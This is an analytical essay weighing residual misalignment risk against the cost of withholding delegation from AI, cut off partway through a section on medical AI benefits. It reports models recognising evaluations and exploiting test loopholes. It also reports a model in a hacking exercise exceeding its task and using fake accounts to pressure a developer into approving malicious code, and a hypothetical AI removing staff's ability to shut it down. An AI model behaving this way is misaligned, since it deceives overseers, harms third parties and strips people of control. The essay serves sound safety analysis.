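# Delegating to AI that may be misaligned: weighing the remaining risk against the cost of holding back

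## The choice between delegating to AI and holding back

Suppose an AI company has trained a model that passes every test its staff know how to run. It answers honestly, refuses dangerous requests and writes better research code than most of the staff. The company must now decide whether to put the model in charge of its AI research, including choosing experiments, allocating computing power and training its successor. Nobody would approve each step, because the reason to delegate is that the model works faster than anyone can check. Delegating would speed up the research and bring any benefits sooner if the model's motives are what they seem, but otherwise the company would have handed the design of its next system to a model with different goals from its own.

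People could lose control of AI systems gradually, without a single dramatic betrayal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written about a future in which AI systems build their own successors. In a passage quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, the company warns that occasional alignment failures could build on one another, becoming more common and harder to explain, until people no longer control the systems.

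Delegation means letting an AI system make and carry out decisions without a human approving each one. Withholding delegation can mean refusing outright, delaying, or narrowing the job, for instance by keeping the system as an adviser whose plans a person must approve. Withholding lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because an adviser can still mislead a person who is unable to check its advice. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system is working towards and what the people responsible for it intended. Residual misalignment risk is the probability, after all available training and testing, that an AI's motives would lead it to cause catastrophe. "Motive" here means whatever inside the system determines which outcomes it pursues, and doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. The definition excludes catastrophes that happen because a criminal uses an obedient AI to make a weapon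 or because a well-meaning system makes a mistake.

Extinction, the death of every human being, is different from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, replace or switch off the AI systems that run things. Permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. Under such systems, humanity might live on in comfort or in misery, or might not survive for long. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes a statement by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, that keeps the two apart. He expects that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, and adds that "most people could die" if this happens. He presents these deaths only as a possibility, and "most people" is still fewer than everyone. A person could therefore coherently put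 loss of control at 30% and extinction at 5%, so a single figure for "the risk from AI" is ambiguous unless it comes with the outcome it refers to.

### How much AI developers already delegate

The opening case is less hypothetical than it would have been a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and Claude ran none of it with full autonomy.

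The 26% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic sampled roughly 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade, so Claude was grading its own contribution. The figure also counts kinds of task, so it gives little indication of how important each one is.

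The oversight figures in the same release may be more informative about delegation. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions that its AI agents made in August. An automated monitor checks actions before they take effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week, and a human reviewer gets the 50 or so with the highest priority. On the definition above, this is delegation on a very large scale, and software does nearly all of the monitoring.

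### One decision and many

A probability of catastrophe can attach to a single decision or to a whole run of them, and people slide between the two. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows what goes wrong. Grant, for the sake of argument, that a 2% chance of destroying the world is acceptable when a company releases one new model. The same allowance then covers the next model, and the one after that, and every rival's models too. If each release carries an independent risk *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* releases ends in catastrophe is

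1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 2%, the cumulative risk passes 50% at the 35th release. A risk of one in a thousand per decision comes to 63% over a thousand decisions.

Independence is a strong assumption, though, because models from one company share data, training methods and presumably blind spots. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a given training method produces treacherous systems, and otherwise no danger. Then 35 releases built with that method carry a combined risk of about 2%, far less than if their risks were independent. When risk is shared this way, a long clean record is reassuring only to the extent that a bad method would have shown itself by now, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same record.

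The usual measure of a risk that persists over time is its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the harm occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year gives a little under a 10% chance of harm over a decade.

### Why passing every test leaves some risk

According to Häggström, no amount of testing can cover every situation and instruction that will arise once a model is in use, and users kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release.

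Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no dangerous act. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, but they cannot rule out lower rates. A system with a failure rate just under that limit could pass every trial and still commit close to 300,000 dangerous acts a month if it made a billion decisions a month. Most of those acts would be far from catastrophic. Good testers also look for hard cases instead of sampling at random, so real tests provide more assurance than this calculation implies, but they still cannot show that the risk is zero.

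The sum also assumes that the system behaves in tests as it behaves elsewhere, and a capable system may be able to tell the difference. Let *m* be the probability, before testing, that a system is misaligned, and let *r* be the probability that a misaligned system would pass anyway. If aligned systems always pass, then the probability that a system which has passed is misaligned is

*mr* / (*mr* + 1 − *m*)

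Start with *m* at 10%. If the tests catch nine misaligned systems in ten, so that *r* is 10%, a pass brings the probability down to about 1%. If misaligned systems usually recognise the tests and behave themselves, and *r* is 90%, a pass brings it down only to about 9%. At *r* = 100% the tests teach nothing at all. (The numbers are invented. Nobody has a measured value for *r*, which is most of the trouble.)

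There is evidence that *r* has been getting worse. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Training can have the same effect even when the model isn't trying to deceive evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders struggle to tell whether training made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

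A 2026 case shows how awkward this choice can be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on, as was their standard practice then, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

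Here the testing did reveal bad behaviour. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were being evaluated. In the formula, a better score can mean that *m* has fallen or that *r* has risen, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Häggström adds that a company can't test a model without giving its own testers access to it. If the model can manipulate people, the testers are exposed to that danger before anyone has established that access is safe.

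### How large people think the risk is

In September 2026 these probabilities reached a public that had mostly never heard of them. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." Axios reports that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

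Many people took this for a blunder, or for marketing by fear a few weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares. The dates count against the marketing theory, because Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), had set out much the same worry ten months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at the company. He described most current language models there as "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about later ones, so his 10% is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet.

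Other people have been giving figures for years. The most systematic recent set comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's reasons, and then revised their ratings.

| Whose estimate | Event | Time span | Probability | Reported by |
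|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | AI causes human extinction | None given | 10–20% | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% | Axios |
| Delphi panel | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
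| Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% | Saeri and colleagues |

It is tempting to read down the probability column and conclude that informed opinion sits somewhere between 10% and 25%. The column does not support that, because the rows are about different things. Amodei's phrase could cover extinction, loss of control or something milder, such as a dictatorship that AI props up. The Delphi panel's bar for catastrophe was far lower than extinction. More than a million deaths would meet it, but so would more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a bad enough cyberattack could do that without killing anyone. The panel's "dangerous capabilities" category also takes in misuse and accident alongside misalignment, and the 21.5% assumes that governments and companies add no new safeguards. (With practical safeguards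 in place, the panel still put it above 10%.)

All of the figures are judgments, because there is no record of past AI transitions from which to count disasters. The Delphi result's 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, and a panel can agree closely and still be wrong. Saeri and colleagues write that their values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." The numbers still have some value, because these people work closely with the technology and could have assigned tiny probabilities to disaster, but did not. However, no row in the table gives the residual misalignment risk of a particular act of delegation, such as putting one model in charge of one company's research, and there is no sound way to derive that risk from a forecast about the whole world over ten years.

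### METR's review of Anthropic's risk assessment

Developers' statements about specific models come closer to addressing that narrower question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that catastrophic harm from the misalignment of its models was unlikely. Roughly, it argues that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm. It considers undetected severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely." According to the report, misalignment that appears only in particular contexts is harder to exclude, but its expected harm is low, and monitoring and security would probably contain it.

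The argument depends heavily on its third step, which is based on four lines of evidence that Anthropic grades between "somewhat unlikely" and "unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained these models, and the alignment tests. Four moderately reassuring lines of evidence can together justify "very unlikely" if they do not share a flaw. Models' ability to recognise tests would be a shared flaw, since experience with earlier models presumably depends on earlier tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that this ability may be more common than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the overall rating was "low," up from "very low" in the previous report.

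METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in giving the models good motives, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

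The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had raised a similar doubt in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) put the risk at "very low but not negligible," based partly on the weeks in which the public had already been using the model without a major incident. The lack of incidents is reasonable evidence about a model too weak to do great harm, but poor evidence about a model that could delay causing harm.

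A low rating that depends on models' limited capabilities holds only while those limits last. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities whose limits reassured the reviewers are also getting harder to measure. METR's "low" and Hubinger's "over 10%" can both be reasonable, because METR was judging the models that Anthropic had in July 2026, while Hubinger was judging their successors over ten years.

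## When imperfect alignment is good enough to delegate

How much residual risk is acceptable depends on what a particular delegation could gain or lose. Call the probability of catastrophe *p*. Let *B* be the gain if delegation goes well and *L* the loss if it ends in catastrophe, both measured against withholding. Delegating has the higher expected payoff when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as

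*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability.

Suppose a retailer could let an AI agent approve refunds without a clerk. An aligned agent would save $300,000 a year, but a misaligned one would cost the retailer $2.7 million before anyone stopped it. Delegating breaks even when the probability of misalignment is $300,000 divided by $3 million (the savings plus the loss), or 10%. If the real risk is 2%, delegating gains the retailer $240,000 on average, which it would give up by waiting for proof of perfect alignment.

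Now imagine an AI that could run a medical research programme, laboratories included. It would save ten million lives if its motives were good, and kill all eight billion people alive if they were bad. Counting each life equally, the break-even probability is 10 million divided by 8.01 billion, or about one in 800. (Anyone who also counts the generations who would never be born will get a far smaller number.)

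These two cases need very different evidence. In the earlier example where misaligned systems usually recognised the tests, a system that had passed still had a 9% chance of being misaligned. Even if only one misaligned system in ten caused a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.9%. That is acceptable for refunds but about seven times too high for the research programme. METR's verbal ratings have a similar problem, because a risk that a careful reviewer calls "low" could easily be above or below one in 800.

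Withholding can also be unsafe, since a rival's AI or an engineered pandemic could cause the same catastrophe. If that would happen with probability *q* even without delegating, what matters is the risk that delegating adds, and the break-even for that added risk is (1 − *q*)*B* / (*B* + *L*). With *q* at 10%, the break-even falls from one in 800 to about one in 890. A higher *q* therefore doesn't justify accepting more added risk from AI, unless delegating would itself reduce the other dangers.

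### Accuracy, alignment and reach

The break-even rule takes *p*, *B* and *L* as given. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, look at where those numbers come from. They start from the fact that people delegate to imperfectly aligned agents all the time. Clients hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and patients trust doctors who spend less time on their case than they would like, because the adviser or doctor knows more than they do. Economists have long had models of this, but the classic ones assume that the employer knows how the agent's preferences differ from her own. Nobody knows that about an advanced AI. (One of the five authors, Benjamin Levinstein, works at Anthropic, though he did most of this research at the University of Illinois.)

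In this framework, a person called Alice decides whether to delegate based on her beliefs about three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how well the agent's beliefs fit the facts. Value alignment is how closely its objectives match hers. Reach is the range of actions open to it, which also affects the decisions it will face. An AI that can manipulate people skilfully, or conduct high-stakes negotiations automatically, has options Alice never had and will get into situations she would not.

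Herrmann and colleagues assume that Alice and the agent both maximise expected utility, meaning that they pick the action with the best probability-weighted result, given their own beliefs and preferences. Real AI systems may have preferences that conflict or change with context. Herrmann and colleagues respond that if delegation is hard to justify with a consistent and transparent agent, it will be harder with an erratic and opaque one. That seems right for their negative results, but it doesn't support the positive ones, because an erratic agent might fail at decisions where a consistent one would do well.

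### Why delegating every decision takes near-perfect alignment

Begin with an AI whose values are exactly Alice's, so that only its beliefs can differ. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, worked out when she should be willing to let such an expert make any decision at all for her, which they compare to granting power of attorney. The condition is total trust. Write E for Alice's expectation and A for the AI's. Alice totally trusts the AI if, for every quantity *X* and every threshold *t*,

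E[*X* | A[*X*] ≥ *t*] ≥ *t*

In words, whenever she learns that the AI's estimate of something is at least *t*, she also expects it to be at least *t*. The theorem is that

E[payoff of the AI's choice] ≥ E[payoff of *O*], for every decision and every option *O* in it,

if and only if Alice totally trusts the AI. Dorst and colleagues also proved that total trust amounts to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on every reasonable way of measuring accuracy.

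A single lapse is enough to break the condition. Suppose the AI will value a project at either 100 or 50, and that on hearing "100" Alice would expect the project to be worth only 80 to her. If the alternative is a sure payment of 90, the AI will take the project whenever it estimates 100, and Alice will get 80 on average in those cases instead of 90. She should make that decision herself, however good the AI is at everything else.

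The second theorem, from Herrmann and colleagues, lets the AI's values differ too. Call a full description of the AI's beliefs and values a profile, and let *c* be any profile that Alice thinks possible. Write *u* for her utility, and *v* and A for the AI's utility and expectations under that profile. Alice should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for all actions *a* and *b* and every profile *c*,

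E[*u*(*a*) | *c*] > E[*u*(*b*) | *c*] implies A[*v*(*a*)] > A[*v*(*b*)]

Near-perfect alignment requires that if Alice would prefer *a* to *b* after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants (its profile), the AI also prefers *a* to *b*. It follows that whenever the AI thinks one event more probable than another, Alice must think it at least as probable once she knows the AI's profile. She only has to agree with the AI after learning its profile, so the AI can know things she doesn't and may choose differently than she would have on her own.

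If Alice and the AI would disagree about *a* and *b* under one profile, the proof constructs two new actions that match *a* and *b* under that profile and have the same results as each other under every other profile. The AI's choice between the new actions then makes a difference only where it chooses badly, so Alice does better by choosing herself. The proof requires the set of possible actions to be rich enough to include the new ones, and the AI to be certain of its own beliefs and values. It also requires a couple of other technical conditions, such as the AI sometimes breaking ties either way.

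A realistic version of the trap is a choice between two research plans that are equally good except that one removes the staff's ability to shut the AI down. It doesn't matter which plan an aligned AI picks, but a misaligned AI would pick the one that removes the off-switch. The staff lose nothing by making this choice themselves, so they should do so however small the chance of misalignment. The theorem applies to any misalignment risk above zero, so any remaining risk is a reason to keep at least some decisions in human hands.

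The theorem shows that an imperfectly trusted AI shouldn't get *every* decision, but handing over everything as a package could still be better than handing over nothing, because gains on thousands of ordinary decisions could outweigh the expected loss on a few dangerous ones. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for broad handoff on roughly these grounds, arguing that AIs will make much better decisions than people on a range of consequential subjects. Someone who believes that can accept the theorem and still hand over the package, provided the risk for the whole package is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). The better reply to Forethought is that people can hand over some decisions and keep others. If they lose little by keeping the off-switch, a package that leaves it out is better than one that includes it.

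### Why a known class of decisions takes less

Most trust between people is limited to particular subjects. In an example from Dorst and colleagues, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They define this kind of deference as giving an expert power of attorney over decisions whose outcomes depend only on the answer to a particular question.

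Herrmann and colleagues give an example of how much disagreement this allows. Alice will soon be offered a bet that pays her 1 − *x* dollars if it rains and costs her *x* dollars if it doesn't. She doesn't know *x* yet, and she thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will forecast either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Alice believes the AI is so underconfident that it says 60% when rain is certain and 40% when it is certain to stay dry.

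Whatever the value of *x*, Alice can expect to do at least as well by letting the AI decide whether to take the bet as by deciding alone. If *x* is 50 cents, she can expect to make nothing by deciding alone. The AI would take the bet when its forecast is 60% and refuse it when the forecast is 40%, which earns her 25 cents on average. She and the AI would still disagree about some bets. If *x* is 90 cents, the AI refuses even when its forecast is 60%, while Alice, if she knew the forecast, would take the bet and make a sure 10 cents. The AI therefore fails the test for universal delegation, but it is a good choice for bets on rain.

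Alice would do better still by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself. *Local Trust*, an informal LessWrong essay on the theory, makes the same point about doctors: a patient can prefer the doctor's judgment to her own and still improve on it by adding what she knows about her medical history. This is a good argument for keeping an AI as an adviser when there is time to listen to it, but it is weaker when the AI makes thousands of decisions an hour or might slant its forecasts.

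The theory of limited deference is incomplete. Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone who would delegate to an expert all decisions that depend only on a given question must totally trust the expert on that question. Justifying delegation requires the converse, that anyone who totally trusts the expert on a question would delegate all those decisions, which they only conjectured.

### Two examples with boxes

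The rain bet involves a disagreement about facts. Some misalignment of values can be tolerable too, but the agent in Herrmann and colleagues' "noisy expert" example is slightly too misaligned. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she opens it. Her agent, Bob, has better information, because he can look inside another box first and rule out one of the three values. But his interests differ from Alice's. Opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 3 less to him than to her.

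The eager Bob opens the box whatever he sees, which gives Alice the same 2.0 she would get alone. The reluctant Bob opens it only when he has seen the −5 elsewhere, which gives her an average of 11/6, or about 1.83. The average over the two Bobs is 23/12, or about 1.92, which is slightly less than 2.0, so Alice should keep the decision.

If Bob shared her values, she would delegate to him. He would leave the box shut only after seeing the 8 elsewhere, and her average would rise to 2.33. Bob's information raises her average by 0.33, and his misalignment lowers it by 0.42. If there were just over one chance in five that Bob was fully aligned, and otherwise he was as described, delegating would still raise her average. At these stakes, an agent that is probably misaligned can still be worth using.

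Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a scoring system, although it contains an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the conclusion. The gains in their table of Bob's twelve possible situations add up to 43/12, but they give the total as 32/12. The conference version of the paper (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) has the same incorrect total.

The scoring system itself has a bigger problem. As defined, the net score is losses from errors minus gains from correct acceptances, with lower scores better. A missed gain counts once as an error and again because it is absent from the gains. Consider a gamble with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 12. Accepting it has an expected payoff of −1, so Alice should refuse. But accepting scores 6 − 5 = 1 and refusing scores 5 − 0 = 5, so the score favours accepting. It is safer to compare expected payoffs directly. (When Alice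 and Bob face the same set of decisions, the simpler criterion in the paper compares only their losses, and that one does agree with expected payoff.)

The other example isolates reach. Here Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each box is equally likely to come up for whoever is deciding.

| Box | Possible contents | Average if opened | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Alice or Bob |
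| A2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Alice or Bob |
| A3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Alice or Bob |
| A4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob only |
| A5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob only |

Either of them would leave A3 shut. Alice alone averages (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67. If she delegates, she averages (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.9. Bob is no wiser than Alice and no more devoted to her interests, but he has access to better boxes. Herrmann and colleagues point out that if an agent's worst option were better than Alice's best, she should delegate to that agent even if it were trying to hurt her.

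### When the stakes are extreme

Nothing very bad can happen in either example. To see how much depends on that, suppose Bob in the second example may be hostile, meaning that he tries to make Alice's payoff as low as he can. With five boxes, the worst he can do is leave the good boxes shut and open A3, which gives her an average of −0.33. Compared with deciding alone, Alice gains 1.23 if Bob is aligned and loses 1 if he is hostile. The break-even probability of hostility is 1.23/2.23, or about 55%, so she should delegate even if Bob is slightly more likely than not to be hostile.

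Next, give Bob access to a sixth box that is certain to contain −100. An aligned Bob would never open it.

| Boxes Bob can open | Alice's average if Bob is aligned | Alice's average if Bob is hostile | Break-even probability of hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 1.90 | −0.33 | 55% |
| Five, plus one containing −100 | 1.58 | −16.9 | 5% |
| Five, plus one containing −1,000,000 | 1.58 | About −167,000 | One in 180,000 |

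Bob's information and motives are the same in every row, but adding one option that is useless to an aligned agent lowers the acceptable risk from 55% to one in 180,000. So when the stakes are catastrophic, reach may be the most important of the three properties, and the most useful thing to know about an AI's reach is the worst action it includes.

An AI's job description is a poor guide to how much trust the job requires. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, an essay on the plans people make for advanced AI, distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust. People hand over trust when they rely on an AI not to do them great harm, even though it could. An adviser with no formal power can require much more trust than an agent that makes decisions about refunds of up to $100.

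*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on the economics of organisations to argue that real authority tends to go to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that prepares the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority even if managers still approve every decision.

A task that looks narrow can also be broad in practice because of the tools that come with it, as happened with the open internet connection in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise. The AI company in the opening example would overlook this on a larger scale if it treated "running our research" as one class of decisions. That job comes with access to computing power, the company's code and the design of the next model, and an AI could use any of them to gain influence elsewhere. The formal case for limited delegation covers decisions whose outcomes depend only on one question. If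 the choice of an experiment also affects who controls the company's servers, an AI's excellent record at choosing experiments is evidence about only part of what it is deciding.

People usually find out whether an agent deserves more responsibility by giving it a little and watching what it does. Herrmann and colleagues simulated this as repeated choices between delegating and not delegating, using a standard algorithm that balances trying things out against sticking with what has worked. It settled on the better policy across various set-ups, provided the payoffs didn't vary too much. They add that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise. In the last row of the table, Alice would need about 540,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk per trial was below one in 180,000, and she could lose the million on any of them.

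Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model a learner that tries to avoid catastrophe over many rounds, where some mistakes are irreversible, and can ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They proved that, in general, any learning algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough for an algorithm to learn when mistakes are recoverable, an algorithm can also learn it safely when they aren't, and it needs help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has a similar positive result, assuming that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones.

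The exception is encouraging for ordinary accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing on an unfamiliar road, but much less so for misalignment. The learner in these models is built to avoid catastrophe and asks when it should, whereas an AI that wanted the outcome its overseers were trying to prevent would have no reason to ask.

### Limits on scope, reversibility and duration

A useful limit on scope has to hold even if the AI's motives are bad. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies such limits in a medical setting. A treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the other 60%. Treating a patient it helps is worth 1 and treating a patient it harms is worth −1, so without further information a hospital treats nobody and gets 0. The hospital then lets an AI see a characteristic that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks the AI how that characteristic relates to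 the need for treatment.

In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned AI could instead report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so this false report is consistent with everything the hospital already knows. The hospital treats the wrong 60% and loses 0.6. By the break-even rule, the hospital should consult the AI only if the chance of misalignment is below 40%.

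The hospital can reduce its risk by giving the AI less information. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a characteristic that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause at most that 1% to be wrongly treated, whatever its motives. In a revised *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) add a second safeguard. The hospital sets how many patients in each group get the treatment, and the AI chooses only which ones. The hospital can audit totals much more easily than individual judgments. They also find that a cautious hospital should rely on the AI first in groups where the treatment is about as likely to help as not, and use it in more predictable groups only as the hospital becomes willing to accept more risk.

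However, limiting the AI to 1% of patients also limits the benefit to 1% of patients. In that example the best-case gain and the worst-case loss are both 0.01 per patient. With a cap of 10% they would both be 0.1, so the break-even probability is 50% either way. Lowering the cap reduces the possible loss but doesn't turn a bad bet into a good one. To raise the break-even probability, a limit has to reduce the worst-case loss by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit, as taking away the sixth box did. Catastrophic options are the obvious candidates for removal because most ordinary work never uses them. For example, a refund agent does its job just as well without access to the payroll system.

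Who enforces the limit also matters. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to make errors less harmful. These are sensible instructions for a well-meaning AI, but as protection against misalignment they are circular, because a model follows them only if its motives are already good enough. Withholding a password works whatever the model's motives, provided the model can't get it some other way.

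The scope of a delegation also has to include every copy of the model. A thousand refund agents that run on the same model may share the same hidden motives, and if they act together, they could do far more than a thousand times the harm that any one of them could do alone. A company that approves each job separately can therefore end up delegating broadly without anyone having approved the combined scope.

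Reversibility reduces *L* directly. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, says that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes." Whether a mistake is recoverable depends partly on the people affected by it. A retailer can claim back a wrong refund if someone notices in time, but nobody can take back a model's weights once they are on the internet. An arrangement can also become irreversible even when each decision is easy to undo. If the retailer lays off its clerks and forgets how they worked, it can still reverse any single refund but may be unable to do without the agent.

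Shortening an agent's contract does not by itself make delegation more worthwhile, because it cuts the savings along with the risk. The refund agent saves $25,000 a month and might cost $2.7 million, so the break-even hazard rate is about 0.9% a month whether the contract lasts one month or two years. Short terms also don't prevent harm that takes a few seconds. They are worth having when the hazard rate rises over time, for instance as an agent collects passwords and other systems come to depend on it. They are also worth having when better evidence may arrive before the renewal date, provided that renewal is a real decision and the work can stop if the contract isn't renewed.

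The AI company could use these limits to divide up the job it was considering delegating. It could let the model choose experiments for a month, on isolated machines with a fixed computing budget, and have staff rerun the experiments to check the results. The worst case would then be mostly a wasted month, as long as nobody copies the model's code into other systems without checking it. Training the successor is riskier because the successor might inherit bad motives that nobody can detect, and it would go on to do many other jobs. Retraining it later would help only if someone realised that something was wrong. The company could delegate the experiments and leave the training to staff, but it would lose much of the speed that made delegation attractive.

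## What is lost by withholding delegation

The break-even rule needs a figure for *B*, the gain from delegating. The medical research example used ten million lives, but that number was invented. A defensible figure has to be based on an estimate of what people would go without if they did not delegate.

Part of the loss is delay. If a cure that would save a million people a year arrives in 2036 instead of 2035, a million people die who would have lived. If humanity never delegates and never finds the cure another way, a million people continue to die every year. Holding back can also leave people exposed to dangers, such as an engineered pandemic or a war, that a capable AI might have helped prevent.

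Delaying AI gives up less than refusing it permanently. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that everyone alive will die anyway unless somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. He concludes that developing it, even at a substantial risk of extinction, is better than stopping AI entirely. His comparison, right or wrong, is with stopping permanently. Waiting two years gives up two years of benefits, and Decker himself allows that some safety is worth having.

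### Why 170,000 deaths a day is a ceiling

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes the path without superintelligence as one on which 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion.

Only the deaths that earlier delegation would have prevented count as a cost of withholding it. Some people would die whatever AI did. An AI that only gave advice would save some of the others, so their deaths don't count either. Let *f* be the share of deaths that remains. Suppose that AI with broad delegation would halve the number of deaths, while AI limited to advice would cut it by 40%. Delegation then accounts for the last ten percentage points, so *f* is 0.1, and a year without it costs 6.2 million lives instead of 62 million. (These percentages are invented too. Nobody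 has measured *f*.)

Bostrom's timing model makes a short wait look more than three times as deadly as it would be even if AI could prevent every death. The model gives people a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, set so that they have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch removes nearly all of that risk at once. The real yearly risk averages 0.76%, because most people's risk stays low for decades and climbs late in life.

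### Diagnosis mostly needs advice

Some of the best recent evidence that AI could save lives comes from medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that the company's researchers also described in *Science*. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating what the results mean before settling on a diagnosis.

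The researchers tested it on simulated cases that unfold step by step, so the system had to ask for each piece of information. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine that covered an earlier version, every decision also carried a virtual cost, which discourages ordering every test available. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the main results:

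| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference materials | Doctors without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On records from American emergency departments, which are closer to what doctors see every day, the system got 80% right and the doctors 47%.

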